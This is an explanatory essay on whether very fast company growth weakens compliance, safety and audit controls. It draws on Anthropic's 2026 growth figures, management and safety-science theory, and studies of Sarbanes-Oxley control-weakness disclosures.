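# Does very fast growth weaken safety and control functions in technology companies?

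## What hypergrowth, control functions and erosion mean

Some technology companies multiply their revenue, customers or staff within a year or two. Critics often say that such a company has outgrown the people and procedures that keep it safe and lawful. The claim is plausible but hard to test as it stands, because "outgrown" can refer to several problems: too few people to check all the cases, new staff who don't know the rules, reviewers whose decisions are ignored, and staff who became less careful while nothing was going wrong. A company can have any one of these problems without the others, and a slow-growing company can have all of them.

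People close to such companies disagree about how much control they need. In the University of Montpellier's *Why is it so difficult to manage a company experiencing hypergrowth?*, executives of very fast-growing companies told interviewers that they preferred building competence to imposing disciplinary controls. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported a more worried view of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. The investor Paul Kedrosky argued that a workforce with many recent hires could strain a company that presents itself as mission-driven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged the same day that commercial and political pressure would not decide how fast the company develops AI. None of these statements shows what happens to controls, since the executives have an interest in the answer and Kedrosky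 offered an argument without documenting failures.

### Growth in revenue, customers and staff

Hypergrowth is growth that at least doubles a company's revenue, customers or staff in a year, though the term is often used more loosely. The World Economic Forum's *What is hypergrowth, and what can we learn from it?* (2016) traces the term to the Harvard Business Review and describes hypergrowth as the steep part of the growth curve. The software company airfocus attributes a threshold of more than 40% a year to the Forum. At 40%, a company takes about two years to double.

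The three kinds of growth can differ widely within one firm, as they did at Anthropic. The figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying $100,000 or more a year grew about twelve-and-a-half-fold, from about 950 to over 11,900. Staff numbers grew much more slowly, from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to that September.

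Anthropic is in hypergrowth by all three measures, but the measures matter for different controls. A team that screens customers has more work as the number of customers grows, while the share of newcomers on staff depends on how fast the staff grows. Customer numbers can understate the screening work, since the same customers may do far more than before. Dina gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier.

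### Control functions and the three lines

A control function is a group whose job is to check or limit what the business does, such as compliance, risk management, security, safety or internal audit. The three lines model is the usual description of how these groups fit together. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already worked this way, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, popularised the model internationally in 2013. The IIA reissued it on 8 July 2026 without changing its core structure, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

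The first line is the business. At an online bank, this includes the team that opens accounts and wants to open more. That team is responsible for the risk that some new customers are criminals, and it runs the identity checks. The second line is made up of specialists, such as compliance officers, who advise on what counts as an adequate check, monitor the results and challenge the account team when they are poor. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of the other two. Auditors report to the board as well as to management. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that this helps them raise problems without undue influence from the managers concerned.

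Real companies don't fit this scheme exactly. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, points out that an information security team designs and runs controls, which is first-line work, and also advises and challenges other teams, which is second-line work. Finance departments also do both kinds of work. A safety team at an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) can too, if the same people build a model's safeguards and judge whether they are good enough.

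The model also gives control functions less power than the word "control" suggests. In the 2026 wording that Marks quotes, second-line roles provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", with no mention of a veto. A compliance officer can stop a product launch only if a law, the board or the chief executive has granted that power, and a chief executive who granted it can usually take it back. The Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* also states that adopting the model is no "silver bullet", because much depends on the audit team's standing, scope and resources.

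### Internal controls and material weaknesses

Control functions are groups of people, while internal controls are procedures that prevent or detect errors, fraud or breaches of rules. Internal controls range from a second signature on a large payment to a requirement that engineers submit a safety case before anyone can release a system. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

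Financial controls have the best public record, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies that file accounts with the US securities regulator to report on them. A material weakness is a flaw in these controls serious enough that a significant misstatement in the accounts could go undetected, even if none has occurred yet. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) explains the test under the 2004 auditing standard. There had to be more than a remote likelihood that the controls would miss an error, and the error had to be material, which roughly means large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. The test therefore excluded near-certain errors of a few dollars, as well as huge errors with only a remote chance of going undetected.

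Ge and McVay identified 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, with 493 separate deficiencies in total. The companies often attributed these to a lack of qualified accounting staff. Such disclosures are useful but narrow, since a company can keep accurate books while criminals launder money through its app. They also depend on someone looking for weaknesses. Clients of large audit firms were more likely to report one, even after accounting for the companies' complexity, size and profitability. Ge and McVay suggest that large auditors may search harder because they face greater legal liability.

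### Four forms of erosion

Erosion means that a control works less well than it used to. Fast growth might cause erosion by bringing in more work, new employees, more money and a run of apparent success. Erosion takes at least four forms, and a hypothetical payments company can illustrate each.

A **capacity shortfall** occurs when control work arrives faster than staff and systems can handle it, so cases pile up or go unchecked. Suppose a company's software flags 1,000 suspicious transfers a day and 20 analysts clear them all. A year later the company has four times as many customers, the software flags 4,000 a day, and 40 analysts clear 2,000. After a month, 60,000 transfers are waiting. The analysts are as good as before, and managers still act on what they find. The company can add capacity or limit the work. A growth cap, a binding limit on new customers, assets or output until controls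 improve, at least stops the gap from widening.

**Loss of experience.** The share of staff who know the risks and the rules falls when most of them are new. This can happen even when there is no queue. Suppose the company now has enough analysts to review every flag on time, but 60 of the 80 are in their first year. A fraud ring that the company caught three years ago returns with the same pattern of tiny test payments. The analysts who would recognise the pattern see only a quarter of the cases, and their new colleagues mark the rest as harmless.

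**Loss of authority** means that the control function still exists but can no longer delay or stop the business. For example, the head of compliance asks the company to postpone a launch in a new country for six weeks, until the identity checks can read local documents. The chief executive launches on the planned date. For the next country, the compliance review takes place a week after the launch. The reviewers have enough time and expertise, and they are right, but their conclusions don't affect either launch.

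**Drift in norms** happens when departures from safe practice come to be seen as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a busy engineer changes the payment code without the required second review, and nothing breaks. Others do the same. Over time, engineers come to ask for a second review only on big changes, and new colleagues learn the shortcut as the procedure. The control has weakened even though the written rule hasn't changed and nobody was overruled. Whether someone eventually objects depends on the company's risk culture, the shared habits that determine whether people raise risks and whether anyone acts on them.

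These problems can occur together, since a long queue can tempt staff to skip steps. They need separate names because they have different remedies. For example, hiring another 40 analysts won't make a chief executive listen to a head of compliance he or she ignores.

### Neglect and absence

Deliberate neglect, where managers know that a control is failing and choose to leave it that way, can look just like erosion from outside. For example, the payments company's finance chief works out that the likely fine costs less than 40 more analysts, and refuses to fund them. A different company might never have had the control, because it opened in ten countries without ever checking its customers against sanctions lists. That isn't erosion either, although growth makes the gap more harmful because more sanctioned people can use the service.

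If a company lacked a check when it had 50 customers, growing more slowly would not have supplied it, so fast growth did not cause the gap. To show erosion, an investigator needs to know the state of the control at two dates, and public figures often cover only one. For example, Dina reported that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Without a matching figure for 2025, nobody can tell from this estimate whether enforcement got better or worse.

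Separating erosion from neglect takes evidence of what managers knew and when, such as budget requests, board minutes and internal warnings. The distinction is not always clear, because a shortfall that nobody foresaw starts to look like neglect if managers read about it for months and do nothing. Ge and McVay concluded that poor internal control usually went with "an insufficient commitment of resources", which could describe a company that could not hire accountants quickly enough or one that did not want to.

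### Measuring erosion

Each form leaves different traces, and each trace has an innocent or misleading reading.

| Form | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity shortfall | Control staff relative to workload; cases arriving against cases cleared; size and age of the backlog | Staff can empty a queue by closing cases in bulk or by flagging fewer of them |
| Loss of experience | Median tenure; share of staff in their first year | Newcomers may have long experience from elsewhere |
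| Loss of authority | Decisions that the function delayed or blocked; objections that managers overruled | Few blocked decisions may mean that teams fix problems before the review |
| Drift in norms | Exceptions to written rules; near misses; incidents | Incidents come late, and a rising count may reflect better reporting |

Median tenure follows almost mechanically from staff growth. If nobody leaves, the median employee joined when the company was half its present size, so median tenure equals the time that staff numbers took to double. At Anthropic's growth rate of 2.7 times a year, that is about eight and a half months. EconoTimes reported Kedrosky's estimate of roughly nine months, which is therefore credible, but it mostly restates the growth rate and adds little independent evidence of trouble. Tenure also leaves out experience gained elsewhere. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's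 *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) reported that junior roles fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hiring in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. A senior recruit may understand the risks of the field well but still know little about the company's own rules.

The ratio of control staff to the rest of the business cannot by itself show whether control has weakened. One problem is that the result depends on how the business is measured. Anthropic roughly tripled in size in a year, according to 华尔街见闻. A control team that also tripled would have kept its share of the workforce, but each member would be covering about four times as many large customers and nearly five times as much revenue. The bigger problem is that software can do control work. A program that checks every customer's name against a sanctions list can replace many clerks and miss fewer matches than they did, so the staff ratio can fall sharply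 while control improves.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), contains evidence on both sides. It found that the company processed more contracts and wrote more code per person as the use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, spread. 华尔街见闻 noted that support departments stayed lean with the help of agents, automated review and outsourcing. A small finance team at such a company is therefore not, by itself, a sign of erosion.

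But the agents also produce work that somebody has to check. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention had become the bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects this to a long-standing idea in safety science, that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

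A falling staff ratio therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of how well the control works. One fairly direct measure is the catch rate, the share of known bad cases that the control stops. Testers slip these cases, such as account applications with forged documents, into the normal stream at the start and end of the year. Suppose the payments company goes from one analyst per 10,000 customers to one per 50,000. If the catch rate stays at 95%, software has probably made up for the missing people. If it drops to 60%, the control has eroded, and the company still has to find out whether thin staffing, inexperience or skipped steps caused the drop.

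## How fast growth could weaken controls

The usual arguments that fast growth weakens controls come from five bodies of work on other subjects. The economist Edith Penrose studied what limits a firm's growth rate, and the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool studied why companies struggle to copy their competitors. Larry Greiner studied how companies reorganise as they grow, Jens Rasmussen studied industrial accidents, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of two space shuttles. Each argument therefore needs an extra step before it applies to control functions at technology companies, and some of those steps are weaker than others.

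### Why control capacity grows slowly

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Penrose argued that a management team is more than its members. She called it "a collection of individuals who have experience working together" (quoted in Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*). A company can hire individuals, but they gain experience of working together in that company only after they join.

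Mahoney (2009) argues in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* that the number of existing managers limits how many new ones a firm can absorb in a given period, because existing managers must greet, place and instruct them. By this reasoning, a firm that expands faster than this limit, deliberately or by accident, becomes less efficient. As the new managers learn, existing managers have more free time and the firm can absorb more people.

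In *The Growth of the Firm*, an article summarising her theory a year after the book, Penrose (1960) wrote that existing management sets "a fundamental limit" to expansion even if the firm can buy everything else it needs. In her theory, this limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become, because a firm with enough time to adapt its administration could keep expanding indefinitely.

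The extra step is to treat a control function as a team of this kind. Suppose the payments company from the previous section, where 20 analysts each clear 50 flagged transfers a day, hires 40 more analysts. For three months, each newcomer clears 25 transfers a day and takes up a quarter of an experienced analyst's time, so the experienced analysts spend half their time teaching. During those months the team of 60 clears 1,500 transfers a day, half the 3,000 a manager would expect from headcount alone.

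How much this matters depends on how long the training takes. With those figures, each experienced analyst could train at most four newcomers at once, so the team could grow fivefold in three months, which is more than almost any company needs. But if a new senior investigator needs half of a colleague's time for a year, the team can at most triple in that year, and only if the experienced investigators do no casework. Penrose's limit probably matters most for senior reviewers, whose judgement takes longest to teach.

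Penrose's own case study can't show whether the limit is tight. It covers the Hercules Powder Company, an explosives maker that expanded its fixed assets by a little over 5% a year. She credits the company's quality control and handling of explosive hazards with driving several competitors out of one market. That fits the idea that slow growth leaves time for good controls, but she doesn't compare Hercules with a fast-growing explosives maker.

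According to Lockett and colleagues, the economist Paul Geroski doubted that the limit matters much in practice, arguing that the costs of expanding have few discernible effects on how firms grow. Their own study of Swedish firms, however, found that past growth from within held back later growth. Even if Geroski is right, fast growth may still weaken controls. A company short of experienced managers can assign the ones it has to sales and engineering and leave compliance to newcomers. Revenue would then grow as fast as before, and only the compliance team's work would suffer. The limit may also be tighter for some firms than for others. Tan and Mahoney argue in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* that it is looser for companies that can develop new managers quickly.

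*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) argues more broadly that a company can raise its spending instantly but needs time to build know-how. It compares know-how to the water in a bathtub, with spending as the tap and know-how that goes out of date as the leak.

Spending more doesn't fully make up for lost time. Dierickx and Cool call the penalty for haste "time compression diseconomies". A company that spends a steady amount on research learns more than one that spends twice as much for half as long. They attribute this to diminishing returns, because each additional dollar achieves less when time is fixed. Similarly, they say, business students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except time.

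Some control work plausibly has this property. A finance team closes the annual accounts once a year, so a larger budget can't give it three years of practice in one. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) lists cycle time and limits on absorption among the features that shape these costs. Authority may also take time to build. Dierickx and Cool note that companies can't buy trust but must earn it through a history of honest dealing. A head of compliance who has been right about three past launches has a better chance of stopping a fourth than one who arrived last month.

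But speed doesn't always carry a penalty, as Dierickx and Cool themselves acknowledge for many assets. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how speed affected the cost of 459 oil and gas projects. About 88% would have cost less if the firms had gone faster, and only 12% would have cost more. Building an oil facility is very different from training a fraud team, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every control carries a penalty for speed. For example, a company may be able to install a sanctions filter quickly but need longer to learn which of its alerts matter.

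### A six-month hiring delay

Suppose two companies hire control staff to match their current workload, and both need six months to recruit and train them. Each company's capacity today then matches its workload of six months ago. If the first company's workload triples every year and the second's grows by 10%, both at a steady rate, the first has enough staff for about 58% of its current work and the second for about 95%.

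If workload multiplies by g each year and the capacity to check it lags by d years, that capacity covers g^(−d) of the work. With a half-year lag, a company whose workload triples each year can check 3^(−0.5), or 58%, of its cases, while one whose workload grows 10% a year can check 1.1^(−0.5), or 95%. These shares stay constant as long as the growth rate does, but the number of unchecked cases at the first company triples every year.

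| | Workload triples yearly | Workload grows 10% yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work covered | 58% | 95% |
| Backlog after one year, at the current rate of arrival | About 3 months of work | About 16 days of work |
| Staff with under a year's tenure, if nobody leaves | 67% | 9% |
| The same, if a fifth of the original staff leave and the company replaces them | 73% | 27% |

The backlog figures apply if each company starts with no backlog and drops no cases. If the first company stopped growing, its backlog would still rise to about four and a half months of work before capacity caught up, and the company would then need extra staff to clear it.

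The model's most important assumption is that managers hire for their current workload. If the first company had correctly forecast that its work would triple, it could have hired six months ahead and covered all of the work. If it had expected the work to double, it would have covered 82% of it. In this model, fast growth causes a shortfall only when managers don't foresee it or don't staff for it.

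To cover 95% of its work without forecasting, the first company would have to cut its delay from six months to about 16 days. Recruitment can hardly be that fast, but bringing in software or an outside contractor might be. The calculation holds each person's output constant. If new software doubled that output and the company kept hiring as before, its capacity would rise to 115% of the workload.

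Cases also differ in how dangerous they are. A team that covers 58% of its cases might miss little of importance if it can reliably pick out the riskiest ones first, but it could miss most of the important ones if it starts with the easy cases.

The tenure figures come from similar arithmetic. If staff numbers multiply by g in a year and nobody leaves, the share who joined during that year is 1 − 1/g. If staff grow as fast as the workload, that share is 67% in the fast-growing company and 9% in the slow-growing one. Departures make far more difference in the slow-growing company. If it lost and replaced half of its original staff in a year, 55% of its people would be newcomers, so high turnover can cause much the same loss of experience as very fast growth.

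Inexperience and delay can also compound each other. If first-year staff clear half as many cases as their colleagues, but managers plan as if everyone were fully productive, coverage drops to 38% in the first company and 91% in the second. This extra loss disappears if the newcomers arrive fully trained from similar jobs elsewhere.

### Management that no longer fits the company

A company with enough trained reviewers may still organise them in a way that suited it when it was smaller. Greiner (1972), in *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow*, argued that growing companies pass through a series of phases, each ending in a crisis caused by the management style of that phase.

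In Greiner's account, founders first manage by informal conversation. This stops working as staff numbers rise, so a professional manager introduces budgets, accounting systems and a hierarchy. Employees close to customers then find the hierarchy too restrictive, and headquarters delegates decisions to the heads of plants and regions. Top executives eventually sense that they have lost control of these units, so they hire many headquarters staff to run company-wide programmes of control and review. In time those programmes turn into red tape, and companies try to replace some of them with teamwork.

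The period before headquarters takes back control looks the most dangerous for a control function. A regional manager might enter a new market while the compliance team at headquarters lacks the information or the power to object. According to Greiner, companies that survive a crisis usually grow steadily for four to eight years before the next one, but these periods are shorter in fast-growing industries. A company that gets through a phase in 18 months might still be introducing one set of controls when it needs the next.

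Greiner also thought that easy profits delay reform, because a company in a prosperous industry can make serious mistakes and still report good results. By the same reasoning, executives whose sales double every year would see little in the accounts to persuade them to give a compliance officer more power. In a commentary for the 1998 reprint, he added that resistance to change is greatest at the top, because reorganisation often eliminates or changes the units that senior executives run.

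The model is too imprecise to be strong evidence on its own. Greiner conceded in the same commentary that the phases overlap more than he had suggested, and that he had written mainly about industrial and consumer goods companies. Researchers broadly agree that companies have life cycles but disagree about what the stages are, according to *Corporate Life Cycles and the Evolution of Management*. Greiner's crises also come with size and age, so slow-growing companies face them too, and fast growth only leaves less time to respond.

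### Drift towards the edge of safe practice

Controls can also weaken when staffing and reporting lines stay the same. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and employees look for easier methods, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Together these pressures push the work towards the safety boundary.

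People often can't see how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. If one layer fails, the others usually hold and nothing happens. Suppose engineers at the payments company skip a second review of their code because testers will catch any errors. Meanwhile, the testers run fewer tests because they believe two engineers have reviewed the code. Each group's shortcut would be fairly safe if the other group did its job. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. People in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to save time or money, and none could see the combined risk.

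Rasmussen blamed this drift on competition and cost pressure, but growth could also contribute. It can overwork staff, which gives them more reason to take shortcuts. It can also move the safety boundary itself, since a manual check that is adequate for 1,000 transfers a day may be useless for 100,000. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) argue in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that where hazards change frequently, companies can no longer manage risk by responding to past accidents.

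But growth can also weaken the pressure to cut costs. A company with plenty of cash is further from financial failure than a stagnant competitor, and its managers can allow more slack. Rasmussen's theory therefore doesn't clearly predict which of the two is safer. That depends on whether the extra money reaches the people doing the work, and whether managers press for speed as hard as those at a poorer company would press for savings.

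Vaughan's work explains how people come to believe that departing from the expected standard is safe, which she calls the normalization of deviance. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. In Vaughan's *System Effects*, the engineers' reasoning looks sensible at each step. They found unexpected damage, analysed it, made a correction and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The next flight often came back with less damage or none, which suggested that the correction had worked. When damage became frequent, the engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

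Controls can weaken without anyone breaking the rules. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine), Vaughan says she had expected to find a typical case of misconduct, but learned from the archives that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it. An auditor who checked only whether staff had completed every required step might have found little wrong.

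A fast-growing company builds up successes more quickly, which could make its staff overconfident sooner. A run of successes can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger, but even if every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row.

But a high volume of work can also expose faults. A company that handles ten million transfers a day will see a one-in-a-million error about ten times a day. Growth is therefore most likely to create false confidence about harms that are rare or slow to appear, and it may well improve controls over frequent, visible errors.

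Vaughan also explains why oversight failed to stop the drift. NASA had a four-tier review before each launch, but senior reviewers depended on the project groups for engineering analysis. The internal safety organisation depended on NASA for funding and authority, and couldn't run its own tests. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had reduced its safety workforce while flying more often.

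That last finding is the closest of these examples to a control function falling behind growth. But Vaughan attributes the cuts to budget pressure from outside the agency, which is nearly the opposite of what a company with soaring revenue faces. Later political and budget decisions also helped undo some of the reforms made after Challenger, and NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after a similar drift. So drift can happen without very fast growth.

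### How growth could strengthen controls

Growth can also strengthen controls by providing money for them. In a company of ten people, the same person may approve payments and make them. A larger company can separate those jobs, hire a sanctions lawyer and pay for an internal audit team. The companies Ge and McVay studied often blamed their control problems on a lack of qualified accountants, and growing revenue can pay for them. In Greiner's model, growth produces control staff, to the point where managers have to justify themselves to what he calls a "watchdog audience" at headquarters. NASA made its safety cuts in response to scarcity, which growth relieves.

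Growth also spreads the fixed cost of good systems over more customers. Suppose a strong fraud-detection system costs $10 million. That is $100 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and $1 for a company with ten million. Only the larger company is likely to buy it, and the software can apply the same checks to every customer. More customers also provide more examples of fraud to learn from. Dierickx and Cool use the term "asset mass efficiencies" for this kind of advantage, in which a company that already has a large stock of know-how often finds it easier to add more.

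They also describe how one capability can replace another. Xerox serviced its photocopiers through an extensive network that competitors would have found hard to build. Canon designed copiers that needed less service, which made part of Xerox's network obsolete. Likewise, slow training matters much less if a company can redesign its product to make a type of fraud impossible, instead of training hundreds of people to spot it.

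Success also brings outside scrutiny. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must meet the reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Regulators, journalists and plaintiffs are more likely to target larger companies, and big customers may demand evidence of good security before they sign a contract. Managers may find an outside auditor harder to ignore than their own compliance officer, because the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts.

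Newcomers can also strengthen controls. After the accidents at NASA, the risks its engineers had come to accept looked deviant to outsiders. Someone who arrives from a stricter bank may likewise object to a shortcut that longer-serving colleagues no longer notice. Fast hiring could therefore make staff less likely to gradually accept lower standards, even though a smaller share of them would have experience with the company's own systems.

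These arguments are strong, but most concern a company's size rather than how fast it grows. A company can receive money months before it has found and trained the people it needs, and a detection system can't protect customers until someone has built it. Detailed regulation takes even longer. Rasmussen estimates that US regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate safety rules, and a company that triples in size every year is 729 times its original size after six. Broad legal duties, such as an employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards, can apply before detailed rules exist.

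Both sides could therefore be right. A company that reached ten million customers in two years probably has better controls than one with 100,000 customers, but it may have worse controls than one that took ten years to reach ten million.

### What the two sides predict

A fair test compares companies of similar size in the same business that grew at different speeds. Comparing a young, fast-growing company with an old, large one would mix up the effects of speed, size and age.

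| Evidence | If fast growth weakens controls | If fast growth strengthens controls |
|---|---|---|
| Companies of equal size that grew at different speeds | The faster growers have more control failures | The faster growers have as few or fewer |
| One company before and during a surge | Backlogs grow or catch rates fall | Both hold steady or improve |
| A sudden slowdown in growth | Backlogs stop growing once hiring catches up | Controls get worse as money becomes scarce |
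| A large increase in the control budget | Improvement takes months or longer | Improvement follows quickly |

A study's result could depend on how it measures the strength of controls. When growth attracts auditors and regulators, the number of disclosed weaknesses can rise even if controls are improving. Measuring the share of problems that controls catch avoids this difficulty, but companies rarely publish that figure. Researchers who rely on disclosures need to compare companies under similar scrutiny.

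An investigator would also look for different evidence under each theory. If Penrose is right, a control team's output per person should dip after a burst of hiring and then recover. If Greiner is right, failures should cluster around the points where a company has outgrown its structure, with long periods of few failures in between. Rasmussen's theory implies that slow-growing companies under severe cost pressure should also drift, perhaps more than rich companies that are growing fast. If Vaughan's process is occurring, the records should contain a series of properly approved exceptions, each allowing slightly more than the one before.

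## What studies of many firms show

Research on US banks comes closest to the fair test described above, because regulators hold detailed records of banks' losses. Most of the evidence on other companies comes from the material weaknesses they disclosed in their financial controls. Both kinds of research link faster growth to more problems. But companies leave many weaknesses unreported, and most of the banks grew far more slowly than a company in hypergrowth.

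### Growth and weaknesses in financial controls

Ge and McVay compared companies that disclosed a material weakness with several thousand others on complexity, age, size, profitability and type of auditor. They didn't test growth itself. Age is the closest of these characteristics to growth, since a young company has had less time to develop procedures. The median company with a weakness had been on the stock market for 10 years, against 11 for the rest, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ge and McVay took the other characteristics into account.

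Profitability and size mattered much more. The estimates imply that the odds of disclosing a weakness were about 70% lower for the most profitable tenth of companies than for the least profitable tenth, and about 60% lower for the largest tenth than for the smallest. The odds for the youngest and oldest tenths differed by less than 10%, which could easily be chance. Even taken together, the characteristics did little to predict which companies would disclose a weakness.

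The result for profitability matters because a start-up can double its revenue while losing money. Ge and McVay suggest that unprofitable companies may be unable to pay for good controls or neglect them while trying to stay in business. Another explanation they offer is that auditors look harder for problems at companies that are doing badly.

*Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) examined 779 companies that disclosed material weaknesses between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker and more complex than others, and they were more likely to be growing rapidly or restructuring. *Sustaining competitive advantage through good governance and fiscal controls* (Rahman and Marjerison, 2020), a review of the research, reports that the companies with weaknesses had higher sales growth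 and made larger acquisitions.

Acquisitions and sales growth could cause trouble for different reasons. A company that buys a competitor has to merge two sets of accounts, even if neither business is growing. If a payments company triples its sales without buying anyone, it still has one set of accounts, but with many more entries. Most people who worry about hypergrowth are thinking of this kind of sales growth, so evidence from acquisitions applies only loosely to their concern.

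Doyle and colleagues also separated company-wide weaknesses from narrower ones that affect particular accounts. Firms with company-wide weaknesses were smaller, younger and financially weaker. Those with narrower weaknesses were financially healthy but had complex, diversified and rapidly changing operations.

Suppose the payments company opens in Brazil and Japan in the same year, and its accountants get the tax on foreign income wrong. The rest of its books are sound, so its weakness is narrow. A small software company that is running out of money might have one bookkeeper who approves payments, makes them and records them. That weakness is company-wide, because nobody can rely on any of the accounts. Ge and McVay report that the credit rating agency Moody's also regards company-wide problems as more serious.

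This suggests that when a healthy company grows quickly, particular controls typically fall behind while the rest continue to work. But many start-ups are small, young and short of cash as well as fast-growing, so they may have company-wide weaknesses that slower growth wouldn't fix.

Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and Kinney (2007), in *The discovery and reporting of internal control deficiencies prior to SOX-mandated audits*, studied control problems that companies disclosed before the law required auditors to test their controls. These companies had more complex operations, more recent organisational changes and fewer resources for internal control than companies that disclosed none. This is consistent with the idea that controls fall behind when a business changes faster than managers pay to update them, but that idea applies equally to a company that is shrinking and closing divisions.

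Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues also asked why some companies find or admit their problems. Companies that disclosed problems were more likely to use a dominant audit firm. They also had more past restatements (corrections to published accounts) and more past enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Leone (2007) reviewed both of that year's studies in *Factors related to internal control disclosure*. He accepted that complexity, organisational change and investment in controls were related to disclosure, but found the evidence on incentives "less compelling" and proposed other explanations.

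Rahman and Marjerison cite later studies, by Gul, Fung and Jaggi in 2009 and by Caplan, Dutta and Liu in 2018, that also linked rapid growth to control weaknesses. They attribute the link to the time it takes to find staff and technology, which resembles the delay in the hiring model above. However, they reviewed only factors that had a significant relationship with weak controls, so their review can't show how many researchers looked for a link with growth and found none.

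### Weaknesses that companies don't report

All of these studies count only the weaknesses that someone found and disclosed, so they can overstate or understate the effect of fast growth. Suppose 40 out of 100 fast-growing companies and 40 out of 100 slow-growing ones have a material weakness. If half of the affected fast-growing companies disclose theirs but only a quarter of the affected slow-growing ones do, a researcher will count 20 against 10 and wrongly conclude that fast growth doubles the risk. Now suppose 60 of the fast-growing companies and 30 of the slow-growing ones have a weakness. If 20% of the affected fast-growing companies and 40% of the affected slow-growing ones disclose theirs, the researcher will count 12 in each group and miss a real difference.

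Companies had many control weaknesses that they did not disclose in the years these studies cover. Ge and McVay's sample depends on Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which from August 2002 required executives to certify their conclusions about their companies' controls. From November 2004, Section 404 also required larger listed companies to have an auditor test the controls. *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses* (2009) examined 451 companies that failed this first test. Only 27% had warned investors about any of the problems earlier in the same financial year.

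Auditors did not ensure that companies reported weak controls. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had corrected past accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time of the errors, and that share fell over time.

Growth may affect whether a company reports its weaknesses. Rice and Weber found that companies in need of outside capital were less likely to report an existing weakness. Fast-growing companies often need to raise money, so their disclosures may understate their problems. But companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to report a weakness. Growing companies often hire more experienced executives or move to a bigger audit firm, so their disclosures may look worse than those of a stable company with the same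 problems.

Rice and Weber's results also complicate the link between control weaknesses and small size or poor finances. Larger companies were less likely to report a weakness that they had, while companies in poor financial health were more likely to. Small, struggling companies could therefore dominate the samples partly because they disclose more. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that disclosed weaknesses only in amended reports with 344 that disclosed them at the start. It also found that larger companies were more likely to disclose them late.

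Studies disagree about how a company's auditor relates to its disclosure of control weaknesses. Ge and McVay found a link between large auditors and disclosure when they counted the six largest firms, but it was no longer significant when they counted only the four largest. They suspected that the biggest four were dropping their riskiest clients, who then moved to the next two. Rice and Weber found that clients of the largest firms were less likely to report existing weaknesses, but warned that auditors also influence which companies correct their accounts. *External auditor characteristics and internal control reporting under SOX section 302* found more disclosure among clients of industry-leading auditors, and less among companies that had kept the same auditor for a long time.

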